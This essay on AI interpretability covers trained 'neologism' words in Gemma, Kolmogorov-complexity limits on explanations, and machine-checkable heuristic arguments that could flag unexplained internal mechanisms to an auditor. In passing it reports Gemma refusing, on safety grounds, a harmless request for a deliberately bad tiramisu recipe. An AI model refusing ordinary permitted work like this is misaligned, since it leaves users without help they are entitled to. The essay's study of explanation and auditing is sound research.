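Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for what machines know. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and expect the difference to grow as machines surpass people at more tasks. They grant that existing words might be enough to describe any machine concept, but think the description could be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" could still explain what a house is, but would have to do so every time they mentioned one.

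A new word also reminds readers that they still have to find out what a unit tracks. If researchers call the unit a "sentiment neuron", readers will make the common mistake of assuming that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

To teach a language model a new word, the researchers add it to the vocabulary and adjust only its embedding, keeping the rest of the model frozen, until prompts containing the word produce the right kind of answer. In one experiment, Google's Gemma rated several of its own answers to each instruction, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers used the word to ask for extremely good ones, and 3.2 when they asked for extremely *not* good ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds.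 It had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so the word reflected something about the model's own standard, which the researchers had not defined.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to test whether a model could define such words. They trained words for seven concepts in a small Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each. The examples showed how each word affected answers but never defined it. They then asked the model what the words meant, and checked its replies by putting them into prompts in place of the new word. In the table, 0 is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 matches the training examples.

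| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The long definitions worked almost as well as the words themselves, except for the frequent use of "like". A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped produce the definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have noticed how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than relying on anything Gemma said about its meaning.

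A definition can also score well without being accurate. The definition for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with random strings of characters. This made the model's answers even worse than the deliberately wrong ones in the training data, which is why the definition scored 127.

### Give me a lack answer

Some of the synonyms make little sense to people. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled", which produced about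 a quarter as much flattery as the training examples contained.

Some of these oddities may come from the words the researchers used to initialise the new embeddings, which were "accurate" for the three concepts to do with length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that produced "like", they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms may reflect traces of the starting word rather than what training added. This wouldn't explain "lack", however, and such traces can still have a real effect, since asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27 per cent of the gap for short answers.

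In a further experiment, the researchers trained a new word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for five examples in the prompt. A word can therefore convey a property that a person would struggle to judge by reading the answer. But the researchers could define this property in a sentence, as they could the other seven, so these experiments haven't yet revealed a concept that nobody had thought of.

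### Is a new word a description?

Suppose "dax" means a block that is either red and round or blue and square. To tell whether a blue square block is a dax, someone has to know this definition as well as the name. A word trained from examples has no stated meaning, so it isn't a symbolic description by itself. The original proposal for new words makes the same distinction between being able to refer to a concept and understanding it.

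Many ordinary words have the same limitation, though. Few people could define "red", and most learned it from examples, yet "red and round" is a good description. "Red" works in descriptions because people mostly agree on how to apply it to new cases and can correct each other. A word for a machine concept could work in descriptions too if people who had learned it applied it to new cases as the network does.

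The grandmasters partly met this standard, since they agreed with AlphaZero on 46 per cent of the new puzzles. The words trained in Gemma don't yet meet it, because the tests measured how the model responded to them, not whether people could apply them.

Even if people could learn any single word, they might have to learn too many. Describing a model with hundreds of thousands of separate concepts would take a dictionary of that size, and nobody could use a description written in it. Better words could make the description short only if the knowledge contains enough regularity.

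### Why most long strings have no short description

One way to make "no short description" exact is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a string x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

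Most strings have no such shortcut, and counting is enough to prove it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits. There is one program of length 0, and there are at most two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so the number of programs of up to 90 bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁰ = 2⁹¹ − 1

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in 512 of the strings can have a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. Fewer than one in 500,000 can have one at least 20 bits shorter.

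New vocabulary can't remove this limit. If we invent a word for a long string, we can refer to the string briefly, but the dictionary then has to contain it. The word saves space overall only if the string recurs often enough.

The counting argument is about most strings, however, and training doesn't choose networks at random. The argument also doesn't show whether a particular network has a short description. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string. Finding a short program proves that one exists, but a researcher who doesn't find one may have missed it.

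### How much must an explanation leave out?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations of AI. Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g. If g's complexity is lower than f's by more than a fixed constant, the two functions must disagree on at least one input. This is because if they agreed on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f could not have a higher complexity.

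This theorem is sound, but it allows a short explanation to be very good, because one disagreement in a billion inputs is enough to satisfy it. K(f) can also be far smaller than the file of weights, since it is the length of the shortest program that does what the network does. For example, a network with a billion weights that always returned its first input would have a very low complexity.

Rao also makes a much stronger claim, which is false for large tables. If a function assigns a random yes or no to every string of n bits, Rao says, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a program could store 90 per cent of the answers and guess "no" for the rest. About half of those guesses would be wrong, so the overall error would be about 5 per cent.

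The error in the proof can be fixed, and Rao's method does establish the weaker result that, for a random function, an explanation shorter than about 18 per cent of the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But a random function is the worst possible case, and a network that had learned one would be no use on inputs it hadn't seen. Rao's lower bound for smooth functions fails too, because a constant function is smooth and has a very short exact description.

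Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a limit that takes account of how well the model performs. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the input x, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

explanation length + log₂(1/Q(y | x)) ≥ C(y | x)

The explanation here has to be exact enough for a computer to calculate all the model's output probabilities for x. Anyone who has it can calculate Q and then specify y with a code of about log₂(1/Q) bits. The explanation and the code together describe y, so their combined length can't be less than the length of y's shortest description.

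Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 random telephone numbers, which contain about 23,000 bits in all, and recites the full list correctly half the time when asked. Anyone who knows the model's output probabilities can then encode the list in one bit. A complete explanation of how the model responds to the request would supply those probabilities, so the explanation itself needs close to 23,000 bits.

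A complicated answer doesn't always require a long explanation. The result of 1,000 fair coin tosses typically has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best model can give it a probability of only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Encoding the result using the model's probabilities then takes 1,000 bits, and the explanation can be as short as "every sequence is equally likely". The limit matters when a model has learned a great deal of detail that follows no shorter rule, but not when the model can't predict the detail either.

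Suzuki and Wang can't measure how much of a language model's knowledge resembles the telephone list, because they have no practical way to compute C for real tasks. Because computers wrote poorly until very large models arrived, they hypothesize that language needs a long program. Their theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations, and they recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given purpose.

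### From large to incompressible

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues less formally that it seems unlikely anyone could reduce an advanced model's behaviour to a paragraph, because its weights take up terabytes. If someone could, the essay argues, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

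Requiring a description to fit in a paragraph is a very demanding standard. A terabyte is a billion times as large as a kilobyte, so a description could fill a book or even a library and still be smaller than a terabyte file. File size is also a poor guide to the complexity of the contents. For example, a short formula described the network that added modulo 113.

A program could reproduce AlphaZero's network from the rules of chess, the training algorithm and a random seed, if the training run was exactly repeatable. That program would be far shorter than the list of weights, so by Kolmogorov's standard AlphaZero's knowledge is highly compressible, including whatever the grandmasters failed to learn.

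The program would be useless as an explanation. To learn anything from it about a chess position, we would have to repeat an enormous amount of training, and we would end up with the same unexplained network. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not how long it takes to run or how hard it is to understand. The short program here is also very slow, which weakens the essay's suggestion that a short description would have given engineers a more efficient model.

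In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording also pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network contains millions of weights. They concluded that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their properties after training. Someone who accepts this can still want to know what a particular state does, and they can't learn that from the training code.

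For a language model, the short program would also need the training text, which can be very large. More of the model's knowledge could therefore be incompressible, because the text contains names, dates and numbers that no rule generates. But a model that also does well on new text must have found regularities.

The strongest point in the AI Frontiers essay is that compression tends to lose rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Suppose a one-line rule agrees with a network on 99 per cent of a million yes-or-no questions. If the 10,000 exceptions follow no pattern, listing them takes about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. The rule and the list together are less than a tenth as long as the full table of answers, so the network's behaviour is quite compressible. But the list makes up nearly all of that description, and a reader who wants something short will get only the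 rule.

Some of those exceptions might follow a second rule that nobody has noticed. Until someone finds it, they look exactly like exceptions with no pattern.

### The optimistic conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. A memorised list of telephone numbers isn't a counterexample, because rote memory doesn't generalise.

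They give several reasons to think there is something to understand. The world follows laws, so we can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions with an equation and its starting conditions. Training data come from the world and inherit some of this structure. A network generalises to the extent that it has learned the structure, so a good explanation of the network should reveal it.

These steps support the claim that part of what a network knows is compressible. The weakest premise is that people can understand the compressed version. AlphaZero's training program is short but, like a zip file, hardly helps people understand what it encodes. A short account could also be exact without using any concepts that people have, which is close to what Smolensky expected. In the history of science, people have often come to understand things they once had no words for, which is somewhat encouraging.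 But we can only list the regularities that somebody came to understand, so we can't use this record to estimate how many are beyond us.

The conjecture is also hard to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. Most people may be unable to learn an idea that one of the world's best players can. And when someone fails to learn a concept, a defender of the conjecture can always blame the teaching. One grandmaster in the chess study chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, then missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues say the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples. The result is consistent with people being unable to grasp the concept, but also with this player needing more time.

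Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal steps, would be intractable if the conjecture were false. That seems too strong. If people could understand only some of the network's algorithms, researchers could still explain those, and would need another way to deal with the rest.

### Explanations for machines to check

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed dropping the requirement that people understand the explanation of a network's behaviour. It hopes to define formal explanations that an algorithm could find, check and use, however long or strange they were.

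Mathematical proofs are explanations that a machine can check, but the compact proofs for small networks became weak as soon as they left anything out. The centre has therefore worked on what it calls heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. The estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are independent, and changes when someone points out a connection between them. In the earlier example of 100 errors of +1 or −1, it would start at the typical total of about 10, not the worst case of 100, and would rise if the errors tended to have the same sign. This estimate is more useful than the worst case, but it can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed a connection.

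Such an explanation could help an auditor who can't read it. Suppose an algorithm has explained why a model gives safe answers on a large set of ordinary inputs. The algorithm can then flag any later answer that depends on a mechanism missing from that explanation. The auditor would know that an unfamiliar internal state had affected the answer, without having a description of that state. The auditor would still need to test what the state does to find out whether it was dangerous or merely new.
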